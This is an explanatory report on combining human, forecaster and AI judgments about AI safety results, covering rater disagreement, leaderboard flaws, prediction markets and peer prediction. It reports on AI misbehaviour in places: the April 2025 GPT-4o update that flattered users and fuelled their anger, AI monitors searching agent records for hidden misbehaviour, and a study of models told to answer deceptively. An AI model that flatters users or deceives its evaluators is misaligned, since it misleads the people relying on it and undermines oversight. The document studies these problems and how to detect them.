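Most raters judged the output safe. It is also probably safe according to the model, but the estimated chance of harm is 20%, twice what it was before anyone rated the output. If missing a harmful output is more than four times as bad as checking a harmless one, somebody should check this one.

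The calculation assumes that B's and C's ratings are independent, given whether the output is actually safe. If C just copied B's rating, the second "safe" would add no information and the correct result would be 33%.

In practice, nobody knows *a*, *b* and π beforehand. The usual procedure starts with a guess *pᵢ* for the probability that output *i* is unsafe, which can be the share of its raters who said so. It then estimates how often each rater catches unsafe outputs:

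*a* = (sum of *pᵢ* over the outputs the rater called unsafe) ÷ (sum of *pᵢ* over all the outputs she rated)

The estimate of *b* works the same way, using 1 − *pᵢ* and the outputs she called safe. The estimate of π is the average of all the *pᵢ*. The procedure then puts these estimates into the odds calculation to get an updated *pᵢ* for every output, and repeats the cycle until the numbers stop changing.

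This works because reliable raters tend to agree with each other. Unfortunately, people who share a misconception also agree with each other. If most raters have the same blind spot, the procedure will conclude that they are accurate and that the one person who sees the harm is unreliable. McCoy and Prelec object to several related models on the grounds that they only look for the group's consensus. (Their own method also uses each person's prediction of how the others will answer.)

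Rare harms also make a rater's catch rate hard to estimate. If a rater has seen 100 outputs and only 10 were unsafe, an estimated catch rate of 60% has a typical error of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 10), or about 15 percentage points. Mixing in outputs that experts have already labelled would help with both problems, if the experts can be trusted.

### When raters disagree

Experts and crowds can disagree substantially. In the DICES data, a safety expert at Google labelled each of the 350 conversations and a panel of five other experts verified the label. The crowd's majority disagreed with the expert label on 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and the reverse happened in 4%. The crowd wasn't necessarily wrong, because these experts also write the guidelines for raters and may have applied rules that ordinary people don't know or don't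 share. But using the crowd's ratings to predict the experts' verdicts would have made the chatbot look much safer than the experts thought it was.

Raters also disagree with each other. Researchers often measure this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if raters always agree and about 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.24 for the DICES ratings.

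Some of the disagreement among raters is associated with their demographic group. Rastogi and colleagues recruited 637 people, spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 AI-generated images together with the prompts that produced them. When asked about harm to themselves, women gave higher scores than men with a probability of 0.55, and Black raters gave higher scores than White raters with a probability of 0.57. These effects are small, since a probability of 0.50 would mean no difference.

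Small effects can still change a panel's verdict. Rastogi and colleagues simulated safety panels by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from all other raters. The South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 of the set's 450 bias images (about 6%) as biased when the corresponding panels of other raters passed them.

Ali and colleagues found a gender difference in text as well. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. After adjustment for age, politics, ethnicity and country, men rated the model's replies as 18% less toxic than women did. All the prompts were related to gender and the model had no safety filters, so the gap could well be smaller for ordinary conversations.

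However, knowing someone's demographic group doesn't help much to predict their ratings. Within the groups Ali and colleagues compared, alpha for toxicity was only between 0.33 and 0.44, so people disagreed a lot with members of their own group. The 2025 analysis of DICES also found that demographics predicted safety ratings only weakly.

For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI model were. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3%. The researchers had chosen requests that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, which limited how much the traits could explain. They also studied requests rather than a model's answers.

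All of these studies used provocative or borderline material, so they probably overstate how much people disagree about ordinary outputs. Li and colleagues found that people disagreed most about requests in the middle-to-high range of harmfulness.

### Noise, or a harm that only some people see

When raters disagree because of carelessness, misread instructions or guessing, the disagreement is noise, and averaging the ratings is the right way to handle it. But averaging can also hide a real harm.

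Suppose an image contains a stereotype about a group that makes up 10% of raters. Of the raters in that group, 80% call it harmful, compared with 5% of everyone else. Overall, 12.5% of raters object (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 5%). A harmless image that each rater has a 12.5% chance of flagging by mistake would get the same average rating, and both images would pass a majority vote. A majority of five randomly chosen raters would flag the stereotype less than 2% of the time.

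The organiser can easily tell the two images apart if they know who the raters are and look at each group separately. Asking people again later also helps, because considered objections tend to come from the same people each time, while careless mistakes come from different ones. Raters can also give their reasons, as many did in the image study.

When a study compares many groups, some will seem different by luck. With 30 groups and the usual 5% significance level, one or two would stand out even if all the groups were the same. Rastogi and colleagues corrected for this when they tested which groups' members agreed with each other more than with outsiders. After the correction, the only clear results were for Black raters as a whole and for Black raters in the two younger age groups.

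Experts also disagree when they rate model outputs. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from AI models to made-up messages about mental health. Although the psychiatrists shared a scoring guide, their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be fatal, and least about ADHD.

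The psychiatrists' disagreement seems to reflect different priorities, with very little carelessness. Some were consistently stricter than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third paid most attention to cultural context. If one rates an answer 2 and another rates it 5, the average of 3.5 represents neither opinion. Jafari and colleagues conclude that more raters wouldn't resolve such disagreements. That seems right, although estimating how common each view is among psychiatrists would take a larger sample than three.

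Some evidence suggests that majority voting discards useful information. When Ali and colleagues trained models on their ratings, keeping all the individual ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than using majority votes. This result is about training, so it doesn't show that keeping the disagreement would make a crowd estimate more accurate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) draws on the same study to argue that majority votes can mismeasure harm for the people most exposed to it.

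An organiser who needs one number can still publish the average, but should put the highest group rate next to it. A developer needs the average to estimate how many users will complain, but needs a minority's own ratings to find out whether the model insults that minority.

### Ranking models by comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model turns pairwise comparisons into a ranking. It gives each model a positive strength *w* and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability

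*P*(*i* beats *j*) = *wᵢ* ÷ (*wᵢ* + *wⱼ*)

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely. Suppose model A beats model B in 75 of 100 comparisons, and B beats model C in 60 of 100. If C's strength is set to 1, B's is 1.5 and A's is 4.5. The predicted chance that A beats C is 4.5 ÷ 5.5, or 82%, even though nobody has compared A with C directly. Leaderboards usually convert strengths to a scale on which a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. On that scale, A is 191 points above B, and B is 70 points above C.

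Only the ratios between strengths matter, so if every model became more dangerous to the same degree, the scores wouldn't change. A tie between two dangerous answers counts the same as a tie between two harmless ones. A single strength also can't describe a model that is safer than its rival on self-harm but worse on weapons. The predicted result for A against C would then depend on which topics people asked about.

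Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks models using visitors' votes. Visitors enter a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. They vote on overall quality, so the ranking doesn't measure safety, but a safety ranking built the same way could have the same weaknesses.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million comparisons of model outputs from Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models. They found that the site let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

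Reporting only the best of several scores inflates a model's result even if all the versions are equally good. To show this, Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. A 17-point gap means the higher-scoring model should win about 52% of the time, and the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary luck. A developer who can hide the lower score benefits from this luck every time.

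The margins of error were roughly 20 points either way, which implies a typical error of about 11 points. If 27 equally good versions each had an error of that size, the highest-scoring one would be rated about 22 points too high on average. More votes on the published version would gradually remove this advantage, but not the advantage of picking the version that the site's voters like most, which may not be the best one. When the researchers entered two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

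Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of private testing, but their paper is inconsistent about the result. In one place it reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20.

Developers can also train models to do well on the leaderboard. In another experiment, the researchers raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a test that closely tracks the leaderboard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. But their test with identical models is easy to check and didn't depend on fake votes.

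### How user approval misled OpenAI

OpenAI had a similar problem with its own users in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

That update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

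Before the release, OpenAI tried the new version on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Its standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but OpenAI went with the users' approval. It released the update on 24 and 25 April, started to withdraw it on 28 April, and later described the release as "the wrong call".

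The users may well have reported accurately what they liked. But flattery is pleasant to receive, and people who act on bad advice find out that it was bad only after they have rated the answer. Asking more users wouldn't have removed that shared bias. Making user approval part of both the training and the check before release made the problem worse, because a model trained to win approval will do well in a trial that counts approvals, whether or not it has become safer.

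OpenAI's situation was a bit like the example with raters A, B and C. A few good judges had doubts, but a large number of weaker ones were satisfied, and OpenAI went with the larger group. This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't include figures for how strongly users preferred the update or how many testers had doubts, so we can't work out what result a better way of combining the two groups' judgments would have produced.

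### AI models as raters

AI raters are cheap enough to check far more outputs than people can, which makes them attractive for finding rare harms, but they don't always agree with human raters. Rastogi and colleagues had a small model from Google's Gemma family rate their images. Its ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.02 with those of human raters, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. Telling the model to answer as a member of a particular demographic group raised the correlation to about 0.23. Current models are much stronger, so this is weak evidence about how closely they would match human raters.

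Several AI raters may do better than one, especially if they can talk to each other. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into groups of three. Each model first answered alone, then the group exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree on an answer.

In all four tasks, the answers the models agreed on were more accurate than the average of the answers the same models had given alone. The models estimated the number of disks in a jar, reviewed research papers, forecast football results and, in the safety task, judged whether records of an AI agent's work contained signs of hidden misbehaviour. For the jars, the average squared error on a logarithmic scale fell from 0.195 to 0.164. Letting the models see each other's estimates without discussion also helped, but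 less.

The researchers also tried groups of three copies of the same model, but only for the jars and the papers. These groups did no better than the average of that model's separate answers. This fits with correlated errors, since each copy has little information that the others lack. We don't know whether the safety task also needs models from different developers, or whether larger models would benefit as much from discussion.

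A single model beat the mixed group in three of the four tasks. Google's model was the best at jars and football but the worst of the three at reviewing papers, where Anthropic's was the best. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues see this variation as a reason to use a mixed group, because nobody can know in advance which model will be best. That is a good argument if there are no known answers to compare with. But an organiser who has a few hundred outputs with trustworthy labels can test the models on those first, and may find that one of them does better alone.

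## Running a prediction market or forecasting poll on an evaluation result

Once a question has clear rules, the organiser can open a market on it or poll forecasters. Both methods produce a probability, but a market price is harder to interpret than it seems.

### What a contract's price means

Suppose a contract trades at 40 cents and pays $1 if OpenAI's next flagship model scores 1.5% or lower in the simulated-workplace test. A trader who thinks the chance of that is 55% will buy, but how many contracts she buys depends on how much money she has and how much risk she will accept.

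Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out when the price equals the traders' average belief. In their simplest model, traders have "log utility", which means that doubling their money would please them as much as halving it would hurt. A trader with money *m* who believes the probability is *q* then buys this many contracts at price *p*:

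*m*(*q* − *p*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *p*))

A negative number means she sells. With $1,000 and a belief of 55%, she buys 625 contracts at 40 cents each, for $250. A second trader with $1,000 and a belief of 25% wants to sell 625 at that price, so supply equals demand at 40 cents, the average of the two beliefs. If the second trader had $3,000, the price would settle at 32.5 cents. In this model the price is always the average belief, weighted by wealth. That could make it more accurate than a simple average if good forecasters get richer over time, but a rich trader with a poor record would also have a lot of influence.

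The economist Charles Manski showed that other attitudes to risk can give very different results. Suppose traders care only about their expected profit and stake everything they have. At a price of 33 cents, a buyer can buy three contracts with a dollar, but a seller can back only one and a half because each one puts 67 cents at risk. There must therefore be two sellers for every buyer, so a third of traders believe the probability is above 33% and two thirds believe it is below. Their average belief could be anywhere from 11% to 56%.

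Wolfers and Zitzewitz consider this an extreme case, because few people bet everything they own on a slight disagreement. They tried several more ordinary attitudes to risk and found that when traders' beliefs were spread over 10 percentage points, the price was usually within a point of the average belief. The gap grew when traders disagreed more and when the price was close to 0 or 100 cents. Both conditions are likely in markets on rare, serious failures.

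Even a price that matches the average belief will be wrong if the traders share a bias.

### Slow payouts, fees and missing traders

Traders also have to wait for their money. If the result is a year away and a savings account pays 4%, a contract with a 95% chance of paying $1 is worth only 0.95 ÷ 1.04, or about 91 cents today. The opposite contract, which has a 5% chance of paying, is worth just under 5 cents. So a trader who is sure that the chance is 95% won't buy "yes" above 91 cents, and won't bet against it unless the price is above 95. Any price between the two can persist even if everyone agrees on the probability. (An exchange can reduce this problem by paying interest on deposits.)

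If fees add a cent to each purchase, the range of prices the same trader won't act on widens to between about 90 and 96 cents. Buyers also usually offer less than sellers ask. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gap is often 2 to 5 cents, so someone who buys at 50 cents may be able to sell at only 48 a moment later. The price might therefore not show a rise from 3% to 5% in the probability of a dangerous failure, even though that would be important news.

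Many prediction markets have few traders. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, describes a case where one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows they are uninformed. On an ordinary exchange, nobody should want to trade with her, so the price can't reflect what she knows. Even well-informed traders have little reason to bet for profit if they all realise that one trader's gain is another's loss. A sponsor can solve both problems by putting in money for traders to win.

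### The logarithmic market scoring rule

Robin Hanson, an economist, invented a way to do this with an automated market maker, a program that is always willing to trade. It is called the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR. Let *y* and *n* be the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts that the program has sold, and let *b* be a number that the sponsor chooses. The cost function is

*C*(*y*, *n*) = *b* ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

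where ln is the natural logarithm. A trader pays the amount by which her trade increases *C*. The current price of a "yes" contract is

*p* = e^(*y*/*b*) ÷ (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

and the price of a "no" contract is 1 − *p*. Buying "yes" raises *p* a little with each contract.

Let *b* be 100 and suppose nobody has traded yet. The price is 50% and *C* is 100 ln 2, or 69.3. A trader who wants to move the price to 70% has to buy 100 ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 84.7, "yes" contracts. That raises *C* to 120.4, so she pays the difference of about 51 units, an average of 0.6 units per contract. She receives 84.7 units if the answer is yes, a profit of about 34, and loses the 51 if it is no.

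Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, give a shorter way to get these numbers. A trader's profit is always

*b* ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

using the probabilities of the outcome that actually happens. Here that is 100 ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5) = 34 for yes and 100 ln(0.3 ÷ 0.5) = −51 for no.

If the trader believes that the chance of yes is 70%, she can work out what she should expect to earn from moving the price to different levels:

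| New price | Profit if yes | Profit if no | Expected profit at a 70% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18 | −22 | 6.1 |
| 70% | 34 | −51 | 8.2 |
| 80% | 47 | −92 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | −161 | −7.1 |

She does best by moving the price to match her belief. While the price is below 70 cents, each extra contract costs less than she expects it to pay, and above 70 cents it costs more. The same holds for any belief *q*. If she moves the price to *r*, her expected profit changes with *r* at a rate of *b*(*q* ÷ *r* − (1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *r*)), which is zero only when *r* = *q*.

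The argument assumes that she trades once, cares only about expected profit and has nothing else at stake. A cautious trader would stop before 70%. Someone who can trade again later might gain by misleading others first.

### What the sponsor can lose

If a second trader moves the price from 70% to 90% and the answer is yes, he earns 100 ln(0.9 ÷ 0.7), or 25, and the sponsor pays the two traders 59 in total. A single trader who moved the price from 50% to 90% would earn the same total, 100 ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5), because the sponsor's loss depends only on the opening and closing prices, however many people trade in between. If the answer is no, the sponsor makes 161.

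A sponsor who opens the market at 50% can lose at most *b* ln 2, or 69.3 when *b* is 100, because the closing price can't go above 100%. With *N* outcomes that start out equally likely, the maximum loss is *b* ln *N*. A market that divides the failure rate into ten bands could lose the sponsor up to 230 with the same *b*.

*LOPMM* (2026), a paper on a related market maker, gives the loss for any opening price. If the sponsor thinks yes has a 90% chance and opens there, it can lose at most about 11 if the answer is yes and 230 if it is no. If the 90% is right, the sponsor's average loss is at most about 33, compared with 69 for opening at 50%. Hanson recommends opening at the sponsor's own estimate to avoid paying traders for information the sponsor already has.

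The choice of *b* is a compromise. When *b* is 100, buying 100 contracts moves the price from 50% to 73%, so one careless trader can distort it. When *b* is 250, the same purchase moves the price only to about 60%, but the sponsor's maximum loss rises to 173. A well-informed trader with little money may also be unable to correct a wrong price.

Experimental evidence supports using the LMSR. In *Crowd prediction systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned over 1,300 people to either an LMSR market or an ordinary exchange where traders dealt with each other. Both groups forecast the same 147 questions, mostly about geopolitics. The LMSR market was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.211 compared with 0.245 for the exchange. (These scores run from 0 to 2, so always saying 50% on a yes-or-no question would score 0.5 instead of the usual 0.25.) The exchange did worst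 on questions with fewer than about 100 traders and soon after a question opened. Hanson's theory predicts the link with the number of traders, though the link was weak. Markets on model safety can be far thinner than any of these; the Spiral-Bench question on Manifold had one trader.

### Scoring and combining forecasts

In a forecasting poll, the organiser scores each forecast once the result is known. Ideally, the organiser uses a proper scoring rule, so that forecasters can expect their best score when they report what they believe.

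The Brier score is proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes 70% and says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Saying 100% would give her 0.30, which is worse because lower scores are better. If the organiser instead graded people by the gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, she would expect a gap of 0.42 from saying 70% and only 0.30 from saying 100%, so the rule would reward her for exaggerating. The LMSR is also based on a proper scoring rule, the logarithmic one, and each trader in effect pays off the previous trader.

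The organiser of a poll still has to combine the answers, and Hanson points out that some reasonable requirements for doing this conflict. One is that if everyone thinks two events are unrelated, the pooled forecast should treat them as unrelated too. Another is that it shouldn't matter whether people learn a new fact before or after the organiser pools their forecasts. The only methods that always meet both requirements are those that copy one person's forecast.

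In practice, the main options are the mean, the median and the mean of the log odds. Suppose five forecasters give probabilities of 1%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%:

- The mean is 28%.
- The median is 30%, and it would still be 30% if the lowest forecast were 15%.
- For the mean of the log odds, the organiser converts each probability *p* to ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), averages the results and converts back. This gives 19%.

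Averaging the log odds gives more weight to the person who said 1%, which is good if she has read the evaluator's test plan but not if she was careless. A single forecast of 0% would force the pooled answer to 0%, so organisers who use this method need to set a minimum forecast above zero.

Organisers can also give more weight to people with good records. In one version of the poll run by Atanasov and colleagues, the most accurate forecaster counted about 16 times as much as the median one. They also pushed the pooled forecast away from 50%, which forecasters call "extremising". For a pooled probability *p*, the formula is

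*p*ᵃ ÷ (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

With *a* = 1.5, which they used for the larger crowd, 70% becomes 78%. Averages tend to be too cautious when people know different things. If two people start from even odds and each gets to 70% from separate evidence, their combined evidence supports about 84%. If they both got to 70% by reading the same article, their combined evidence supports 70%.

Atanasov and colleagues set these weights using three earlier seasons with 346 resolved questions. A new poll on AI evaluations would have no such history, so its organiser would do better to start with the median or a simple mean than to invent weights.

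### When polls match markets

Markets beat a simple average of poll forecasts, but polls can match or beat markets with better methods of combining the forecasts. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, an earlier study involving some of the same researchers, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls to forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. The market price was more accurate than the mean poll forecast in both seasons. But polls of forecasters working in teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and good forecasters and corrected for poor calibration. The polls' advantage was greatest early in long-running questions.

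That market was an ordinary exchange. When Atanasov and colleagues later compared team polls with an LMSR market on 136 questions, the difference was too small to rule out chance:

| Crowd | LMSR market | Team poll |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.203 (430 people) |
| Elite forecasters | 0.173 (122 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

These are Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale. The elite forecasters had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season, and choosing them affected accuracy much more than the choice between a market and a poll. A simple mean of 24 to 28 elite forecasters' estimates was more accurate than several hundred ordinary forecasters. When the researchers extremised the elite market's prices, its score fell to 0.161, which closed most of its remaining gap with the elite poll. However, they didn't assign elite forecasters to the market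 or the poll at random, so the comparison between the two is weaker for elite forecasters than for ordinary ones.

Running both a market and a poll may be better still. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* that combining people's stated beliefs with market prices was significantly more accurate than using prices alone, so the traders must have known things that their trades didn't fully reflect.

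Polls also make it easier to find good forecasters. In the 2024 study, ordinary forecasters' rankings in one season and the next correlated at 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, where one big lucky bet can put someone near the top.

The markets in the 2024 study used play money, so they provide little evidence about what real stakes would add. None of these comparisons included forecasts of AI safety results. Questions about those results also tend to take a long time to resolve and interest few people, and ordinary exchanges did worst on questions of that kind.

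### Conditional questions

A developer deciding whether to release a model could use a conditional contract to estimate the risk of a serious incident. The contract could pay $1 if one happens within six months of release, with all bets refunded if the developer never releases the model. Hanson hoped such contracts could inform decisions fairly directly.

The price of such a contract estimates the chance of an incident *in the cases where the developer chooses to release the model*. This can differ a lot from the risk that release would cause. Suppose the model is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and that release would lead to an incident 2% of the time if it is sound and 30% if it is flawed. Releasing it without knowing which would carry a 16% risk. But suppose the developer also runs private tests, and would release 90% of sound models and only 20% of flawed ones. About 82% of released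 models would then be sound, and the chance of an incident after release would be about 7%.

Traders who understand all this should set the price at 7 cents. The price is low partly because the tests would stop most flawed models, so it would be a mistake to take 7% as the risk of release and skip the tests. Unpaid forecasters who answer the same conditional question should also say 7%.

Now suppose the developer promises to release the model if the price is below 10 cents and to cancel the release otherwise. The developer's private tests no longer affect which models it releases, which removes that source of bias. But traders now have a reason to hide bad news. Say a trader knows the model is flawed and thinks the contract is worth 30 cents. If she buys until the price reaches 30 cents, the developer cancels the release and refunds her. If she stops at 9 cents, the release goes ahead and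 she expects to make more than 20 cents on each contract. A rival who wants to block the release can push the price above 10 cents and get his money back.

One solution is to decide a few randomly chosen cases by lottery, whatever the market price, and settle only the contracts for those cases. Traders then can't affect whether their own bets count. But for a model that might be dangerous, this would sometimes mean releasing it even when the price suggests it is unsafe. Randomising a smaller decision would be more acceptable, such as which of two safeguards a limited group of users gets first.

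The LMSR has the advantage of letting people bet on whether an incident will occur if a model is released, without changing the market's estimate of whether it will be released. Hanson (2007) shows in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that no other market scoring rule allows this.

### Who would pay for a market on model safety?

Prediction markets handle billions of dollars a month, but very little of that is bet on questions like these. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported in January 2026 that sports made up 81% of monthly volume on Kalshi, an American exchange, and 37% on its rival Polymarket. It argued that the questions people most disagree about, such as whether AI will be misaligned, are often slow to resolve, conditional or hard to settle.

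An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026) classified 6,797 (3.5%) of about 194,000 markets on the two exchanges as potentially useful. Monthly volume in those markets was about $466 million, down from a peak of $534 million around the 2024 US election. The analyst used their own definition of "useful" and runs a company that sells AI forecasting, which competes with prediction markets.

A few dozen AI markets had $25 million of trading, mostly on which company would have the best model on a certain date. Kalshi settled its weekly version using visitors' votes on Arena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. Asterisk's analyst concluded that these markets were not good enough to help anyone choose or regulate a model.

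Kalshi's COVID-19 markets may be the closest precedent for markets on official safety results. In 2021 the exchange regularly offered questions that experts had asked for about published case and vaccination numbers. The markets attracted an average of only $8,000 each, and no hospital system or public health agency seems to have used them. Shortly before the Omicron variant arrived, traders in one contract put the chance of German cases passing 35,000 in a certain week at 3%, and the contract resolved yes.

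The Asterisk analysis found that higher trading volume was associated with better accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days. Many evaluation questions would last that long, but the correlation doesn't show that more trading improves accuracy, since popular questions may differ from unpopular ones in other ways.

A market on model safety would therefore probably need a subsidy, and the LMSR formula gives a rough estimate of how much. A trader who correctly moves the price from 50% to 70% expects to earn 8.2% of *b*. If an analyst wants $500 for a day's research, *b* has to be about $6,100, and the sponsor could lose about $4,200 on that one question. A set of 50 questions could cost up to $210,000. An insurer, a government or a large company that buys AI services could afford this, but there is little sign that any of them wants to. According to Asterisk, even Metaculus, which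 has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over ten years, has had little effect on institutions. A developer could also pay, but it would have an interest in which questions the market included.

The sponsor should close trading before the result comes out. Otherwise the first person to read the system card can buy the winning contracts and collect whatever subsidy is left, without having forecast anything.

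Some experts won't want to risk their own money. Abernethy and Frongillo (2011), in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, suggest giving them vouchers to bet with. They also show that a sponsor with a fixed budget can scale the payments so that the most it can lose is the budget.

A poll would probably be cheaper than a market. Forecasters in the 2024 study received gift certificates of $250 for making at least 25 forecasts in a season, plus $100 if they had taken part before. For the 139 people in the elite poll, that comes to at most about $360 per question, excluding the cost of workshops, staff and the earlier seasons needed to identify the elite. Still, a sponsor who only wants an accurate number has little reason to pay more for a market.

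### AI traders and forecasters

AI models could add trades to thin markets at little cost, but the first real-money results of 2026 were poor. Zhang and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March. All six lost money, between 16.0% and 30.8% of their stake. More research was not associated with better results. On Polymarket, where the models could choose their own markets, they lost an average of only 1.1% in a month, although one never traded.

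The models could have lost this money even if they estimated probabilities well. A trader who exactly matches the market's accuracy still loses money on fees and on the gap between buying and selling prices, and some of the models traded hundreds of times. Stronger models have since replaced all of them. Four newer models did better on average over three days of simulated Kalshi trading, but Zhang and colleagues warn that three days is far too short to draw any conclusions.

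Forecasting without trading may suit AI models better. The Asterisk analyst's company says its AI forecasters, which used much older models, outperformed most human traders on a play-money market in 2024. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute projected that AI would overtake the best human forecasters in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

If AI models become the best forecasters, an organiser could ask several of them directly instead of running a market. A market full of AI traders would also have fewer independent forecasts than it appeared to if many of the traders used the same model.

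## Paying for honest answers when no official result will come

Nobody will ever publish an official figure for many of the things people want to know about a model, such as how often it misleads users in private conversations. Without a result, an organiser can't settle contracts or calculate Brier scores, but can still pay people according to how their answers relate to other people's.

Paying raters for agreeing with each other gives them a reason to hide anything unusual. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that 10% of users see bad conduct from a safe model and 40% from an unsafe one. A user then has a 25% chance of seeing bad conduct. A user who has seen it should put the chance that the model is unsafe at 80%, but the chance that another user has seen it too at only 34% (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%). If the organiser pays for agreement, she therefore does best to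 say that she saw nothing.

### Peer prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, fixed this by treating each report as a forecast of what another rater will report. In the example, "I saw bad conduct" implies a 34% chance that the other rater will report bad conduct, and "I saw only good conduct" implies a 22% chance. The organiser scores the implied forecast with a proper scoring rule once the other rater has answered. One way to do this is to pay

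ln(probability of the other report, given hers ÷ probability of the other report beforehand)

which gives these points:

| Her report | Other rater reports "bad" | Other rater reports "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "Bad" | +0.31 | −0.13 |
| "Good" | −0.13 | +0.04 |

Agreeing on "bad" earns about eight times as many points as agreeing on "good", because it is more surprising. If everyone else is honest, a rater who saw bad conduct expects to gain 0.020 points by reporting it and to lose 0.018 by hiding it. A rater who saw only good conduct also does best by reporting it. Each rater's best choice is therefore to be honest if the others are, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The organiser can strengthen the incentive by paying more per point. At $100 a point, a rater who saw bad conduct expects to earn about $3.80 more by reporting it than by hiding it.

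Everyone saying "good" regardless of what they saw is also an equilibrium. Each rater then earns 0.04 points every time, while honest raters average only 0.007, and anyone who says "bad" instead loses 0.13. Raters would earn even more if everyone said "bad". The organiser also has to know roughly how often users see bad conduct from safe and unsafe models, which is hard when the model is new.

Later versions use many outputs to remove the reward for giving the same answer every time. A typical design pays a rater when her answer matches another rater's on the same output, and deducts the same amount when her answer on one output matches the other rater's on a different output. If everyone always says "safe", the payment and deduction cancel, so everyone earns nothing. If 10% of outputs are unsafe and honest raters are right 90% of the time, they agree 82% of the time on the same output and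 about 70% of the time on different ones, so they earn about 0.12 per output. The organiser doesn't need to know any of these rates beforehand.

This doesn't stop raters from agreeing on something easier to judge than safety. Suppose they all call an answer unsafe if it is rude, and 20% of answers are rude. They then agree every time when rating the same answer and 68% of the time when rating different ones. They are paid the difference, 0.32, which is nearly three times what honest raters earn. They don't need to conspire to do this, because tone is the first thing many people notice.

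If every rater sincerely believes that a model's bad medical advice is good, they will all approve it, and the organiser will pay them as if they were right. A rater who notices the problem will usually lose money by reporting it. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes the experimental record of schemes that pay raters without an official result as limited and mixed. Results depend on details such as whether people can earn money by all giving the same answer, according to the paper.

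### Peer prediction among AI models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to judge AI models' answers without an answer key. A small model estimates how likely model B's answer is, before and after reading model A's answer. Model A earns points if its answer makes B's easier to predict. The idea is that someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where other people will go wrong, while someone who hasn't can't predict what a better-informed person will say.

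Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on 37,079 questions, mostly of the kind found in exams, and told some of the models to answer deceptively. When they had an AI model judge the answers directly, it did worse than random guessing at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, even when the answering model was more than 100 times larger than the one doing the scoring. They explain this by comparing the small model to a juror who can't work out the answer herself and so depends heavily on an informant. If the informant lies, her predictions suffer more and he loses more points.

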